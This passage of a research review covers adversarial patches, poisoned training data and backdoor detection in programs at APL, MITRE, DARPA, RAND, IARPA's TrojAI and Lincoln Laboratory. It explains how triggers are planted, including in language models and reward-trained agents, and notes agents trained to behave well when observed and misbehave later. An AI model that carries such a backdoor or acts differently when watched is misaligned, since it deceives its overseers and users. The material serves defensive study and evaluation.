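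The team also tested whether an attacker should place the patch over the part of the picture that most influences the model's answer, and concluded that random placement works nearly as well. The results support this for the 15 easiest targets, where patches designed with random positions succeeded 96 percent of the time at the most influential spot and 95 percent at random spots. For the 15 hardest targets, the rates were 43 percent at the most influential spot, 35 percent at random spots and 24 percent at the least influential spot, so an attacker with a difficult target has reason to consider placement.

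The choice of target made an even bigger difference. When the team placed the patches at random positions, the patch for "banjo" succeeded in 98 percent of pictures and the patch for "alp" in 6 percent. The team could only guess why. To interpret a single success rate for patch attacks, a reader therefore needs to know which wrong answers the testers tried to produce.

### Semitransparent patches

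A large patch works better but is also easier to notice. Fendley and colleagues tried to soften this trade-off by making patches partly transparent. They gave each pixel of the patch an opacity M between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the original scene shows through:

new pixel = M × patch pixel + (1 − M) × original pixel

They defined the patch's obtrusiveness as the average of M over its area. The optimization then adjusted the colors and the opacities together to make this total as small as possible:

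loss = error on the chosen answer + γ × obtrusiveness²

The number γ sets how much visibility counts. The team first gave priority to low visibility, then reduced γ each time the loss had stayed low for several rounds.

The researchers compared large semitransparent patches, 40 to 50 percent as wide as the picture, with smaller opaque patches that were equally obtrusive. Under the definition above, an opaque patch of any size would score 1, so the comparison only makes sense if opacity is counted over the whole picture. An opaque patch 30 percent as wide as the picture is then as obtrusive as a half-transparent one 42 percent as wide. The semitransparent patches performed better overall, whether the targets were easy, medium or hard.

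This lets an attacker get the benefits of a larger patch with less solid color. The team acknowledges that it measured opacity, not human perception, so the result doesn't show that people would overlook the patch. A large, faint pattern could be more noticeable than a small, solid one. An attacker would also have to print the pattern on a transparent material, which the team did not try.

### Patches seen from the side

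In the 2020 experiments, a patch could turn and shrink within the picture but always faced the camera. A real camera often views a patch at an angle, which makes the patch look squashed. In another APL study, *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) used the geometry of a camera to warp each patch as it would appear from a given position, then pasted it into photographs. They varied yaw, roll and loom separately. Yaw turns the patch left or right, away from the camera. Roll turns it in its own plane, like a steering wheel. Loom changes its distance from the camera.

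They summarized the results in a measure called mean attack success over transformations (mAST):

mAST = average over all targets c in C of [ 1/(β − α) × ∫ S(c, φ) dφ, from φ = α to φ = β ]

φ is the quantity that varies, such as the yaw angle, and α and β are the ends of the tested range. S(c, φ) is the share of pictures in which the patch for target c succeeds at that angle. The integral divided by the length of the range gives the patch's average success over all angles, and the final step averages over the set of targets, C. A score of 1 would mean that every patch worked at every angle.

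The team again attacked ResNet-50 with white-box access. They chose 15 targets, five easy, five moderate and five hard based on earlier trials, and tested the patches on 320 pictures at each setting. The table gives the scores for the narrowest and widest design ranges, with distances in arbitrary units.

| Movement | Range used in design | Easy targets | Middling targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
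| Yaw | None | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw | Up to 60° each way | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Roll | None | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Roll | Full circle | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Distance | Fixed at 7 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 4 to 10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Patch success dropped steeply at a yaw of about 60 degrees, where a flat patch looks half as wide as it really is, and was zero in almost every case by 70 degrees. Designing patches for steep angles did not remove this limit. The yaw tests covered 180 degrees in total, so a patch that always worked up to 60 degrees each way and never beyond would score 0.67. That is a more realistic maximum than 1 against which to compare the 0.52 for easy targets.

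The 2020 study and the 2021 study by Lennon and colleagues agree more than Lennon's team suggests. In both, patches designed for more rotation did worse at their best angle but better on average. Lennon's team put more weight on the average and presented its finding that a wider design range generally helps as a contrast with the 2020 study. Hard targets gained almost nothing from a wider range of yaw or roll, so better simulation can't make every attack work.

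When the team combined yaw and roll, each had much the same effect as it had alone, so testers can measure the two separately instead of trying every combination.

An average can still mislead someone judging a particular danger. A patch that works only from straight ahead gets a low mAST for yaw, but it would be most effective against a car driving directly toward it. The team also left lighting, color variation and the shape of the scene to later work.

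Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) explain APL's reasons for this research in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, a summary in APL's technical journal. They write that known attacks had made some people reluctant to use neural networks where safety or security is at stake, and they consider physical attacks the greatest threat to the use of intelligent systems in the real world. They describe the studies as independent research and development in which APL itself had invested. Their summary also covers a backdoor with a physical trigger and lists black-box and system-level attacks among the next subjects. APL's web page *Robust and Resilient AI* includes the evaluation of both adversarial and natural robustness in its description of APL's research.

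### MITRE's photographs of printed patches

Braunegg and colleagues at MITRE printed their patches. They wanted a public collection of photographs that other researchers could use to compare attacks and defenses, and they called it APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged in Context).

The targets were object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. The APRICOT patches make a detector report objects that don't exist, whereas several earlier attacks hid real ones. A patch on a road could, for example, cause a self-driving car to brake for a vehicle that isn't there. The team chose ten kinds of object, including "apple", "person" and "suitcase". For each kind, they made one round and one square patch against each of three detectors, for a total of 60 patches.

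They printed the patches ten inches wide on matte card. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers took the patches to public places and photographed them with their phones, indoors and outdoors, from whatever distances and angles they liked, producing 1,011 pictures. A patch typically filled about 2 percent of the picture, far less than in APL's experiments.

The team counted a success when a detector drew a box that overlapped the patch and labeled it with more than 30 percent confidence. They ignored boxes more than twice the size of the patch, which might mark a real object, such as a bench with the patch on it. Before the volunteers went out, the team had also pasted the patches digitally into other photographs. The table compares the two tests for white-box attacks, in which each detector was tested on the patches designed for it.

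| Detector | Chosen object, digital | Chosen object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Patch size may explain part of the decline, because the patches in the photographs were smaller than the digital ones, which filled 5 to 25 percent of the picture. Among patches for Faster R-CNN that filled less than 10 percent, the success rate for the chosen object was 7 percent in the digital test and 15 percent in the photographs. The rate for any object still fell, from 80 to 41 percent. Only 11 photographs showed a Faster R-CNN patch that filled 10 percent or more, and the attack produced the chosen object in all 11. That is too few for a reliable rate, but it fits APL's finding about size.

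The black-box results were mostly poor. Patches designed for Faster R-CNN made RetinaNet report the chosen object in 5 percent of photographs and almost never did so with SSD. Surprisingly, patches designed for SSD worked on Faster R-CNN in 14 percent of photographs, more than twice their rate on SSD. White-box access therefore doesn't guarantee the attacker the best result, because some detectors are easier to fool than others.

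The figures for "any object" call for more caution. The detectors often labeled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and they might have made the same mistakes with any brightly colored card. Braunegg and colleagues reported no photographs of harmless cards for comparison. The figures for the chosen object are better evidence of an attack, since a detector is unlikely to label a random pattern as a suitcase.

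### Finding the patches

The MITRE team also tested ways to detect patches. They trained a detector on pictures with digitally added patches and ran it on APRICOT. Under a lenient standard for how much the detected area had to overlap the patch, their best version found 98 percent of the patches. Its average precision, which reflects both missed patches and false alarms, was 0.94 out of 1.

But a version trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, with about 98 percent and 0.94. Its training included no adversarial patterns, so it must have relied on clues such as shape, color and texture. The team pointed out that an attacker could probably get past it with a duller patch.

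They tried two other methods that require no examples of attacks. One measures how much a detector's answer varies when parts of its network are switched off at random, since an answer caused by a patch tends to be less stable. The other compresses and reconstructs small pieces of the picture, since an unusual pattern should come out badly. Both helped, although the second also reacted to foliage.

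Other researchers have since used the collection. *Segment and Complete* (2021) describes a method for finding and removing patches and includes a test on APRICOT's photographs. It also introduces APRICOT-Mask, which adds exact outlines of the patches, drawn by hand by three people, to a collection that originally had only rectangular boxes.

However, MITRE's collection of patches is fixed and was made before the defenses existed, so a defense that catches them all has not been tested against attacks tailored to it, like those that defeated the 13 published defenses mentioned earlier.

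### GARD and its public tools

APRICOT became one of the public tools of Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program of DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, sought theory, algorithms and evaluation methods that would make machine learning significantly more robust. Most defenses at the time worked only against particular attacks, according to DARPA's web page for the program, *GARD*. DARPA wanted defenses against broad categories of attack and planned to test them in realistic scenarios.

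In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced the release of tools that MITRE, IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and the company Two Six Technologies had developed. The main one was Armory, a platform that runs known attacks against a defense under set conditions, so that other researchers can repeat the test. MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios for it. The attacks came largely from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates the program.

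Google Research contributed a set of "test dummies", defenses that its researchers already knew to be broken. If testers can't break a dummy, their attacks are too weak, and a good result for a new defense would mean little.

Bruce Draper, who managed the program, compared this openness to cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them. The openness is notable for a military agency, and it makes MITRE's work on patches much easier to check than its work with the Defense Department's red team. *Armory-library*, a later version of the platform, extends it to general users of machine learning.

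According to the announcement, APRICOT lets users "project things in 3D", but Braunegg and colleagues describe only photographs and annotations. DARPA may have meant a later addition or another of the program's datasets.

### RAND's case against the threat

An attack that works in a photograph may not be useful in war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the nonprofit RAND Corporation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argue that attacks meant to hide objects are less of a risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies. In their scenario, one side searches for a valuable enemy asset with airborne cameras, radar and intercepted communications, while the other tries to conceal it. They considered only physical means of concealment, because an enemy with access to the computer network would have more destructive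 options than altering pixels.

An attacker could succeed without knowing the model's design or training data. The RAND team digitally altered small pictures to fool a simple classifier that was normally right 73 percent of the time. White-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model, reduced its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who had to collect their own training data and guessed the model's design wrongly still reduced it to 18 percent.

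The attack was harder to carry out physically than digitally. The team had full knowledge of the three detectors, and digital versions of the patches had reduced detection almost to zero. For the physical test, the team attached printed patches to a Jeep and laid others on the ground while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. The printed patches disrupted the detectors at low altitude, for example by making one Jeep look like two objects. Above roughly 100 feet they had no effect, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a high-flying aircraft would take a patch at least the size of a football field.

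They also argue that a patch that hides a moving vehicle in 99 percent of video frames would not prevent tracking, because at 30 frames a second the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. A note in the report states that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. But two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The detections could then come in clusters with long gaps between them.

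The radar experiment was a simulation. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path, and a metal corner reflector one foot wide appears in that image as a bright spot. When the team added simulated reflectors to vehicles, a detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors placed at random had no effect, and the detector scored 56 percent after it was retrained on examples with reflectors. In practice, the bright spots might also draw attention to vehicles the enemy wanted to hide.

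For intercepted speech, the team compared an adversarial attack with simpler methods. A program that identified speakers correctly 82 percent of the time dropped to 70 percent under the adversarial attack, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent when the team reduced the recording's sampling rate. This supports the team's view that simple methods are often better, but the comparison was not quite fair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. The team also acknowledged that newer attacks on speech systems worked through the air in laboratory tests and might be approaching practical use.

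Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors, because a printed patch would not fool a radar, but they warn against using a simple majority vote. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after two of its three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly, so a vote would have failed too. The car's software also discarded the record of her past movements whenever it reclassified her. A better system would keep track of each object over time, even if its label changes.

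### What the dispute turns on

RAND's argument is strong for a large object that has to stay hidden from distant aircraft. It applies much less to cars, ground robots and low-flying drones, whose cameras may be a few meters from a patch. These are closer to the uses the APL teams had in mind. The 100-foot limit also depends on patch size and camera resolution, and a sharper camera would resolve the pattern from higher up.

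Decoys are a more serious omission. Zhang and colleagues left them out because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. A patch that hides a vehicle has to work almost all the time, but one that creates a false target may need to work only occasionally. MITRE's 17 percent success rate against Faster R-CNN would be useless for concealment, but it could be enough to waste the time of analysts who have to check every alarm, or to make a car brake. Each false alarm would, however, give the defenders an example for retraining.

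The experiments are also dated. They took place between about 2019 and 2022, and the APL and MITRE teams attacked model designs from 2015 to 2017. The percentages they reported are not estimates for detectors in use in 2026 or for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The optical limits are more likely to last, because a patch that is small, distant or steeply angled covers fewer pixels in the image, whatever the model.

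RAND advised the Defense Department to reproduce attacks, in simulation or physically, to find out which ones matter. Its team had failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had reported only their best examples. A convincing test would put a printed patch in front of a real vehicle or aircraft with all its sensors running, and track what happens after the misreading, as in the earlier road-sign example. Testers would also need to try a harmless card of the same size and ordinary camouflage of similar cost, to find out whether the adversarial pattern adds anything. DARPA's SABER program, discussed in a later section, is an attempt to test attacks in the field.

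## Hidden triggers and poisoned training data at APL and Lincoln Laboratory

An attacker using a printed patch faces a model that has finished training, so they have to search for a pattern that happens to fool it. An attacker who can interfere during training can choose almost any pattern and train the model to react to it.

### How a trigger gets into a model

Suppose a company trains a model to recognize vehicles from 100,000 labeled photographs. An attacker adds a small yellow square to 1,000 of the truck photographs and changes their labels to "car". Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its average error over all the examples, so the model has to learn what vehicles look like from the 99,000 unaltered photographs and also learn from the altered ones that a truck with a yellow square counts as a car. A large network has enough parameters to learn both rules, so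 the second barely affects the first.

The company then tests the model on 10,000 new photographs. If none contains a yellow square, the model scores as well as a clean one. Even if one ordinary photograph in 100,000 happens to contain the square, the test has only about a 10 percent chance of including such a photograph, and the resulting error would lower the measured accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. To find the backdoor this way, the testers would need to know which pattern to add to their photographs.

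A trigger can also make a classifier apply a rule instead of always giving the same wrong answer. Drenkow and colleagues describe an early experiment with handwritten digits in which the trigger made a classifier add 1 to the number it reported.

An attacker may need to control very little of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) cites a study in which researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used for a language model's initial training. For three of the four kinds of attack, the effects persisted after the later training meant to make the model safe and helpful. For the simplest attack, which makes a model useless on command, 0.001 percent was enough, though that is still 10 million words in a training set of a trillion.

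### APL's teddy bear

Most academic work on backdoors used digital triggers, which an attacker inserts directly into the image file. To find out whether a physical object could work as a trigger, APL researchers trained a backdoor into a common object detector, using a bull's-eye pattern. When a person appeared with the bull's-eye, the detector labeled the person a teddy bear. Its answers stayed correct when the bull's-eye was absent or appeared with any other object.

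This selectivity makes the backdoor harder to find, because a tester who put a bull's-eye on a car or a chair would see nothing wrong. The attacker needs only an ordinary printed pattern, which looks less suspicious than the brightly colored patches in MITRE's photographs.

Mike Wolmetz, who managed APL's research on human and machine intelligence, says in the APL press release *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI* that one researcher trained the backdoor in "a matter of hours". He also calls it "completely undetectable, for now". Drenkow and colleagues show a picture of the misidentified person but don't report a success rate or how the trigger performed at different distances or angles. The demonstration shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how reliably.

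The attacker also needs a way into the training process. Kiran Karra, an APL research engineer, describes two in the press release. The best models are so expensive to train that organizations often buy them already trained, and those that train their own usually use some data from elsewhere. APL's researchers needed neither, since they were training their own copy of the detector.

### The TrojAI program

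APL later helped test possible defenses in TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA wanted software that could detect trojans quickly, accurately and robustly before anyone used a model. It announced the program in February 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to include removing backdoors.

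The program assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and can't inspect the training data. The buyer has white-box access to the model but doesn't know whether it has a trigger or what the trigger might be. The program didn't cover malicious code in model files, which can do harm without any hidden trigger.

Four research teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, developed the detectors. Staff from NIST, APL, SEI and Sandia National Laboratories tested them. NIST ran the test computers and a public leaderboard. The final report has twelve APL authors, including Neil Fendley and Nathan Drenkow, who also worked on APL's patch experiments.

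### Building thousands of trojaned models

To test detectors, the examiners built 19,264 models for the program, about half of them with trojans. For the early image rounds, their software pasted a computer-generated traffic sign onto a street scene, added a colored polygon as the trigger, and then changed the label for training. Because the software controlled each element, the examiners could vary one at a time to study what made a trojan hard to detect.

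Some triggers worked on every kind of sign, while others, like APL's bull's-eye, worked on only one. To limit a trigger to one kind of sign, the examiners also put it on other kinds during training but left those labels correct. Some triggers worked only in a certain color or position, and a model could contain up to four. Other triggers were photo filters that tinted the whole picture, which was a problem for detectors designed to look for a small patch. In the object detection rounds, a trigger could make the model miss one zebra in a herd but still find the rest.

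APL researchers Chace Ashcraft and Karra had studied triggers that can occur naturally in a scene, and the examiners applied this idea to agents trained with rewards. One agent had to cross a grid without stepping on squares of deadly "lava". The trigger was five lava squares forming a cross, a pattern that could also appear by chance. During training, once the agent had seen a cross, the examiners rewarded it for entering the lava there instead of reaching its goal. In another simulation, a wheeled robot steered toward an obstacle when nearby objects flanked or followed it in a set formation. An attacker could activate such a backdoor by arranging objects around a robot, without touching its sensors or software.

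The researchers also tested whether an agent would learn on its own to behave well while observed and misbehave later. This behavior did not develop naturally in their tests, but they could easily train an agent to do it.

NIST has made the test software and datasets public, so other researchers can repeat much of the work. It also released 28,235 extra models. Some were left over, and others did not meet the program's standards for accuracy or for how often the trigger worked. The dataset's catalog record, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), warns users not to consider these models high quality.

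### The test and its scoring

In each round, the teams developed a detector using a set of models labeled to show which contained trojans. They sent the detector to NIST, which used a machine with no internet connection to run it on models the teams had never seen. The detector had to estimate, without human help, the probability that each model contained a trojan. For many rounds, the examiners held back a third set of models to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test through repeated attempts.

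The examiners at first scored detectors by cross-entropy. For a single model, this is

cross-entropy = −ln(q)

where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. The score for a round is the average over all the models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was about half that, 0.345. A detector that gives a clean model a 90 percent chance of being trojaned scores 2.3 for that model. At 99.9 percent the score is 6.9, though a buyer would reject the model either way. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection.

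The program therefore changed its main measure to the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC doesn't depend on the score at which the buyer starts treating a model as suspicious, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the buyer would get.

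### Two ways to look for a trojan

The teams settled on two main approaches. In weight analysis, a classifier learns how statistics of a model's parameters, such as their average and spread, differ between known clean and known trojaned models. This is fast and doesn't require running the model. It works best on small models when the tester has plenty of example models for comparison. It also works better when the suspect model is a modified version of a public one, because the tester can subtract the original parameters and study what changed. In very large models, traces of a trojan are too faint to stand out.

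Trigger inversion searches for a small change that would make the model give the same wrong answer for many different inputs. The calculation resembles designing an adversarial patch, but a defender uses it to find a trigger that may already be in the model. If an unusually small change works, the model is suspect. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the program's most successful approach, but it needs much more computing and can fail when the trigger is large or complex.

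Trigger inversion can flag a clean model as poisoned, because patches can fool even models that nobody has tampered with. Models also learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". An attacker may be able to exploit one just like a planted backdoor, so a detector that reports one has found a real flaw but not evidence of sabotage. The examiners tried to reduce false alarms by making their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but the problem persisted throughout the program.

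### Results by type of model

Reese and colleagues report trigger inversion results from three research groups. The table shows the best of these results in each round. The model counts cover the whole program, including rounds with no reported trigger inversion result.

| Type of model | Models built | Best AUC from trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | 0.86 to 0.93 in five rounds |
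| Object detectors | 918 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Models for single language tasks | 6,882 | 0.92 to 0.95 in five rounds |
| Agents trained by reward | 1,912 | 1.00 in two rounds |
| Cybersecurity models | 2,568 | 0.99 for Android apps, 0.71 for network traffic |
| Large language models | 194 | 1.00 in one round |

These are strong results for a problem that Wolmetz had described as unsolved, but other methods sometimes did better. In the image round of September 2022, trigger inversion reached 0.86, while one team's better detectors averaged 0.96.

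The perfect score for large language models is limited evidence that the detectors are reliable, because the test set contained only 12 models. If six had trojans, a detector that normally misses one trojan in four would still catch all six about 18 percent of the time. The winning detectors also had only moderate confidence in their answers. Their cross-entropy was about 0.3, roughly what a detector would score if it always assigned the correct answer a probability of 74 percent.

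### Unfamiliar triggers

A buyer's main concern is a trojan unlike those the detector's designers had studied. The examiners got some evidence on this by running detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in the round they were built for and poorly in the other two. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and some from the third of these rounds also did well on models from the first and reasonably well on models from the second. Experience with more kinds of trojan apparently helped, at least within image classification.

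Moving to another kind of model was harder. The general idea of a method might carry over from pictures to text, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. A buyer therefore can't expect a detector that scored 0.93 on traffic signs to work on a translation model.

The examiners also found that detectors often did better on the models supplied for practice than on unseen ones. The detectors did not do noticeably better on the main test set than on the models held in reserve, so repeated attempts had probably not revealed the answers. Over the program, the examiners reduced the number of practice models from 1,000 in the first round to as few as one clean and one trojaned model, and most teams adapted.

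Even thousands of models cover only a small part of what an attacker could do. For one image round, the examiners estimated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million different models, but they had about 300 to analyze.

### Large language models

In the round with the perfect scores, each trigger was a fixed phrase and each response was a fixed sentence, which made the trojans conspicuous. When the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model given only the word "mercury" would supply the other two words, because the attack had trained it on the phrase so often. A defender could find part of the trigger by letting the model finish a sentence.

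Researchers at Purdue University and their colleagues developed a scanner called BAIT that reconstructs the response the attacker wanted. They tested it on 125 language models, including 110 they had prepared themselves. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods they adapted. BAIT also got a perfect score on a revised version of the TrojAI round on its first attempt, without adjustment. This is good evidence that it can handle new phrases, but the attacks still had fixed responses.

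SEI's researchers tested whether detectors could find trojans that work less reliably. An attacker may not mind if a trigger often fails, provided that many people use the model or the attacker can try repeatedly. The researchers took 12 language models that NIST had left out of the round because their triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time, and ran the best detector from each of the four leading teams on them. All four detectors had scored 1.00 in the official test. On these models their results varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing.

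The same weakness did not appear in an earlier round with models that answer questions about a passage of text. When SEI ran every team's detectors on models from that round with unreliable triggers, AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. The difference suggests that the detectors for large language models depended on especially strong trojans, though 12 models are too few to confirm this.

Later attacks were also less predictable. The examiners trained language models to answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to the question. The models wrote advertisements that had not been in their training data, so a defender could no longer search for one fixed sentence. Keltin Grimes of SEI and colleagues used a broad topic, such as computer science, as the trigger and planted it by editing the model's parameters directly. A search for a suspicious word would miss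 such a trigger because no particular word activates it.

The examiners had some success using the internal activity of 40 language models to separate inputs that activated a trojan from those that did not. The median AUC was 0.993. Detection was much easier when the attacker's response came immediately after the trigger (average AUC 0.998) than when it could come anywhere later (0.865). But the examiners needed examples of each trigger to calibrate the method, and a buyer would not have those.

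Reese and colleagues conclude that language models are "a security crisis", since there are too many possible inputs to search and triggers can be abstract. They list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas still to be studied, and the largest model in the program had 9 billion parameters. The program's good results are therefore little reassurance about the most capable systems in use in 2026.

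### What a positive result means

About half the models that TrojAI built had trojans. In ordinary use the share is surely much lower, and this changes the meaning of an alarm. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a trojan, and that a detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models but also flags 5 percent of clean ones. For 10,000 models, the results would be as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
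|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15 percent, have a trojan. If half the models tested had trojans, about 95 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector is equally good in both cases, but the first has far more clean models that can trigger false alarms.

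The example uses a higher rate of trojans than anyone has observed. Researchers who ran TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, and Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. If only 1 model in 10,000 were trojaned, fewer than 1 in 500 alarms would be correct.

The detector is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. Passing the test lowers a model's chance of being trojaned from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a model flagged by both would have a 77 percent chance of being trojaned. Independence is unlikely, however, because a natural weakness in a clean model could cause both detectors to flag it. Consistent with this, the examiners found that combining detectors from different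 teams worked better than combining those from a single team.

### Removing a trojan

A buyer could avoid the problem of false alarms by treating every model as if it had a trojan. The difficulty is that the treatment can damage a clean model and may leave part of a trojan in place. TrojAI measured this trade-off with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

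For example, if treatment reduces a trigger's success rate from 95 to 19 percent, it removes 80 percent of the attack's success. If the model's ordinary accuracy falls from 90 to 81 percent, the model keeps 90 percent of that accuracy. The fidelity is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The first factor counts as 1 for a clean model, because there is no attack to remove. A method that does nothing therefore scores 1 on every clean model and 0 on every trojaned one. If half the models are clean, it averages 0.5, so an average score near 0.5 is poor.

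Deleting some of an image classifier's parameters scored 0.52. SRI International did much better with a method that compares the classifier's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then corrects the activity if it looks wrong. Reese and colleagues give the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The best entry for large language models in a late-2024 leaderboard snapshot scored only 0.52.

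Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. They recommend that organizations check where their data and models come from, monitor models in use, and have an AI red team or certification body test them before deployment. The authors include the program's managers, contestants and examiners, who all had reason to call it a success, and they do. Their negative findings on language models and removal are more credible because they go against that interest.

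### Poisoned cyber defenses

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Poisoning Cyberattacks to Design of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the public record of the PoCyDAIn project. In a one-sentence summary, the laboratory says the project aims to create a framework for assessing how poisoning attacks affect machine learning systems for cybersecurity. The summary doesn't describe the framework or report any tests or findings.

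Cyber defenses are a natural target because they often learn from files and network traffic that outsiders, including attackers, produce. In one of TrojAI's cybersecurity rounds, the examiners trained models on a public collection of about 20,000 PDF files to separate harmless files from malicious ones. Software reduced each file to 135 numbers, such as its page count and how many pieces of JavaScript it contained.

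The examiners worked out which of these numbers most influenced a clean model. They chose 3 to 30 of them as the trigger and set them to particular values in some of the harmless training files. They kept only altered files that could exist as working PDFs. These files were still harmless and kept their original labels, so checking the labels would have revealed no mistakes. But the model learned to treat the trigger values as a sign of safety, so an attacker could give malware the same values to get it past the model.

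Researchers at Boston University detected the trojaned PDF models with an AUC of up to 0.99 by measuring which features had an unusually strong influence on a model's answers. The examiners also used network traffic models, trained to recognize the messages that criminals use to control infected computers. They hid triggers in the messages' content so that the data remained valid. These trojans were harder to detect, and the best trigger inversion result was 0.71.

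These scores measure how well a defender can identify a poisoned model. They don't measure how much malware would get through if the defender missed the model, or whether a firewall or an analyst would catch that malware. Those questions concern impact, which Lincoln Laboratory made the subject of PoCyDAIn.

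## Lincoln Laboratory's methods for measuring robustness

PoCyDAIn has only a one-sentence public summary, but Lincoln Laboratory has published mathematics and software for measuring how well models resist evasion attacks. These tests are digital, so they don't include the effects of printing, cameras or weather on an attack.

### Searching for the worst change

The tester first limits how far an attacker may change an input, then looks for the most harmful change within that limit. Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*, a paper from the laboratory, write the goal as

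max L(f(x + δ), y), over every δ in Δ

Here x is the picture, y is the correct answer, f is the model, and δ is the change the attacker adds. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and Δ is the set of changes the tester allows. The tester keeps the model fixed and adjusts the picture to make the loss large, whereas in training the developer adjusts the model to make the loss small.

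The limit is usually a maximum size, ε, for the change δ, and size can be measured in several ways. An ℓ∞ limit applies to the change in each pixel separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

The choice of rule affects which attacks the test covers. In the earlier linear example, an attacker could move the score by 2 either by shifting all 10,000 pixels by 0.02 or by turning 400 mid-gray pixels fully black or white. The faint change has an ℓ2 length of √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2, and the patch-like change has an ℓ2 length of √(400 × 0.5²) = 10. An ℓ2 limit of 2 would allow only the faint change, so a good result under that limit would be weak evidence of robustness to adversarial patches.

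Nobody can try every change that a limit allows. Projected gradient descent, which Soklaski and colleagues call perhaps the most popular search method, improves the change step by step. For an ℓ2 limit, a common version of the step is

new δ = Π( δ + η × g / ‖g‖ )

The gradient g points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Dividing it by its length, ‖g‖, gives every step the same length, η. If the change is longer than ε, the projection Π shrinks it to length ε.

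Suppose that an input consists of just two numbers and that the model answers correctly as long as this margin is above zero:

margin = 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂

The loss rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). With steps of 0.1, a limit of 0.25 and no change at the start, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Change before projection | Length | Change after projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.50 |
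| 2 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.18, 0.24) | 0.30 | (0.15, 0.20) | −0.25 |

After step 3 the model is wrong. A fourth step would go past the limit again, and the projection would bring the change back to the same point, so the search ends. In a neural network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the tester has to recalculate it at every step.

A tester who stopped after step 1 would have recorded the model as correct at a limit of 0.25, although a change slightly longer than 0.2 makes it answer incorrectly.

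### Robustness curves and weak searches

The tester repeats the search for every picture in a test set and counts how many the model still gets right. Doing this at several limits produces a robustness curve, which plots accuracy against the limit. At a limit of zero, the curve shows ordinary accuracy.

An invented model gets nine of ten pictures right. The smallest changes that would make it fail on those nine have lengths of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A thorough search finds each attack once the limit reaches the length of the smallest change, while a weak search succeeds only when the limit is at least twice that length. The table also includes a second invented model, trained to resist attack.

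| Model and search | Limit 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, thorough search | 90% | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
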